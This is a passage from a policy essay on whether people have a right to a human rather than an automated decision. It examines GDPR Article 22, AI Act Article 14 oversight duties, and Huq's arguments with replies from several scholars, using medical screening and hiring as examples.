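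The federal rule ensures that someone is accountable for each reading, but it makes no exception for software that does better. No such law covers eye photographs, so the FDA could authorise software that reads them without a doctor. This difference is due more to the history of American legislation than to the risks to patients.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents, but even then she can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If software alone rejects a job applicant or reads a mammogram as clear, Article 22 could well apply.

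It is less clear what the human has to do. Official guidelines call for a meaningful review, but Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the regulation doesn't specify whether the reviewer must reconsider the whole decision or only check that the procedure was sound. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes a similar complaint. A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each of the software's answers. Such approval can add little, as shown by the résumé screeners in Cowgill's experiment who knew the software's answer.

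Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include hiring software and many medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to decide each case.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Hospitals and employers therefore have time to find out whether their overseers improve the results.

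Warning overseers about automation bias may not be enough. Solove and Matsumi describe an experiment on COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Researchers gave participants the warnings about the software's limitations that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for judges, but the warnings had no significant effect on their decisions.

All three laws apply whether or not the human decision is better than the software's. Article 22 comes closest to respecting the value of choice, because it lets the affected person decide whether to object. The American rule applies even to a woman who would prefer the software.

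### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a general right to a human decision is not justified. He writes mainly about governments that use software to hand out benefits or punishments. People design and train every such system, so every decision already involves humans to some degree. Huq therefore argues that the right must mean a person gets involved after the software has assessed someone's case.

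Huq then considers four possible justifications, starting with accuracy. He argues that software often makes fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. Its mistakes may fall more heavily on one racial group, but so may people's, and people make more of them. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

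Another justification for human decisions is that people want to take part and give their reasons. Huq doubts that human officials reliably let them. A defendant may find the court system as baffling as an algorithm, and officials make many important decisions without giving reasons. Being judged by a stranger can also be humiliating, so some welfare applicants might prefer software.

A person might instead object that software treats her as a statistic. Huq replies that human officials also rely on generalisations. He accepts that evidence about the individual can matter for deterrence, since people have less reason to obey the law if punishment doesn't depend on what they did. But deterrence is the state's interest, so it can't easily support an individual's right.

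The last justification is that software could harm society by concentrating power in governments and large companies or by making officials complacent. Huq shares some of these worries but thinks individual rights are a poor remedy. People who already have little power against the state may not use their rights, and regular audits could catch more mistakes than scattered complaints.

He does not want software to make decisions for which there is too little data, or those with an ethical component. Where software is suitable, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require sound training data, good performance, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese goes further and suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision. Someone who has waited years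 for an official's ruling on her benefits might already want one.

Huq is right that accuracy can't justify a general right to a human decision. Such a right would also be worth little in a country with one radiologist per million people. But his own example shows why a well-calibrated machine isn't enough. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person looked into the result and found the error. Even a very accurate system will sometimes make such errors, and the people affected need a way to get them corrected.

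### Replies to Huq

Tasioulas thinks that having a decider who can answer for the decision is valuable in itself. A person who loses a court case may still value that a judge considered the law, reached a conclusion and took responsibility for it. Tasioulas cites a psychologist's report that offenders preferred a human judge even when they knew a human might make more errors. Huq suggests that such a preference may be little more than a matter of taste. That seems too dismissive when a court is about to send someone to prison, because punishment expresses blame, and software can't sincerely blame anyone.

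This argument is weaker for medical images. A woman with a clear mammogram normally doesn't meet the radiologist or hear her reasons. Tasioulas borrows Plato's contrast between a doctor who explains an illness and seeks the patient's consent and one who prescribes without listening. Patients have good reason to want the first kind when they discuss a diagnosis or choose a treatment, and they can still have that conversation if software reads the scan beforehand.

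The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2018) argue on democratic grounds that people who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror might one day be a defendant, which gives her a reason to take the defendant's position seriously, and software can never be in that position. This is a good reason to keep juries, but it has little force in breast screening, because a patient whose tumour is missed gains nothing from the fact that her radiologist might one day need a mammogram too.

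Solove and Matsumi question whether officials can calibrate software when people disagree about what a good decision is. They add that consistency can make bias worse, because a biased program used by hundreds of firms could reject the same person at every one, while a prejudiced manager harms only the people who apply to him. These are good reasons to insist on an agreed aim and regular checks, but they don't establish a right to a human decision. Solove and Matsumi also think that people are bad at overseeing algorithms.

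Another reply is political. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision might therefore gain recognition because many people want it, even if Huq has answered each moral argument for it. But support can fall once people learn what they would give up for it, which is one more reason to publish that information.

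Other scholars would replace or supplement the right. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 has secured neither accurate decisions nor individual dignity. It proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", not only at the moment of decision.

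That proposal fits the medical cases well. In TB screening, staff choose the threshold before the software reads an X-ray. In an eye clinic, a specialist could check a sample of the photographs the software cleared. A patient who thinks the liver formula has treated her unfairly also needs a person with the power to correct her score. She did not necessarily have that when surgeons chose, because she would have had to appeal to the same surgeon who passed her over.
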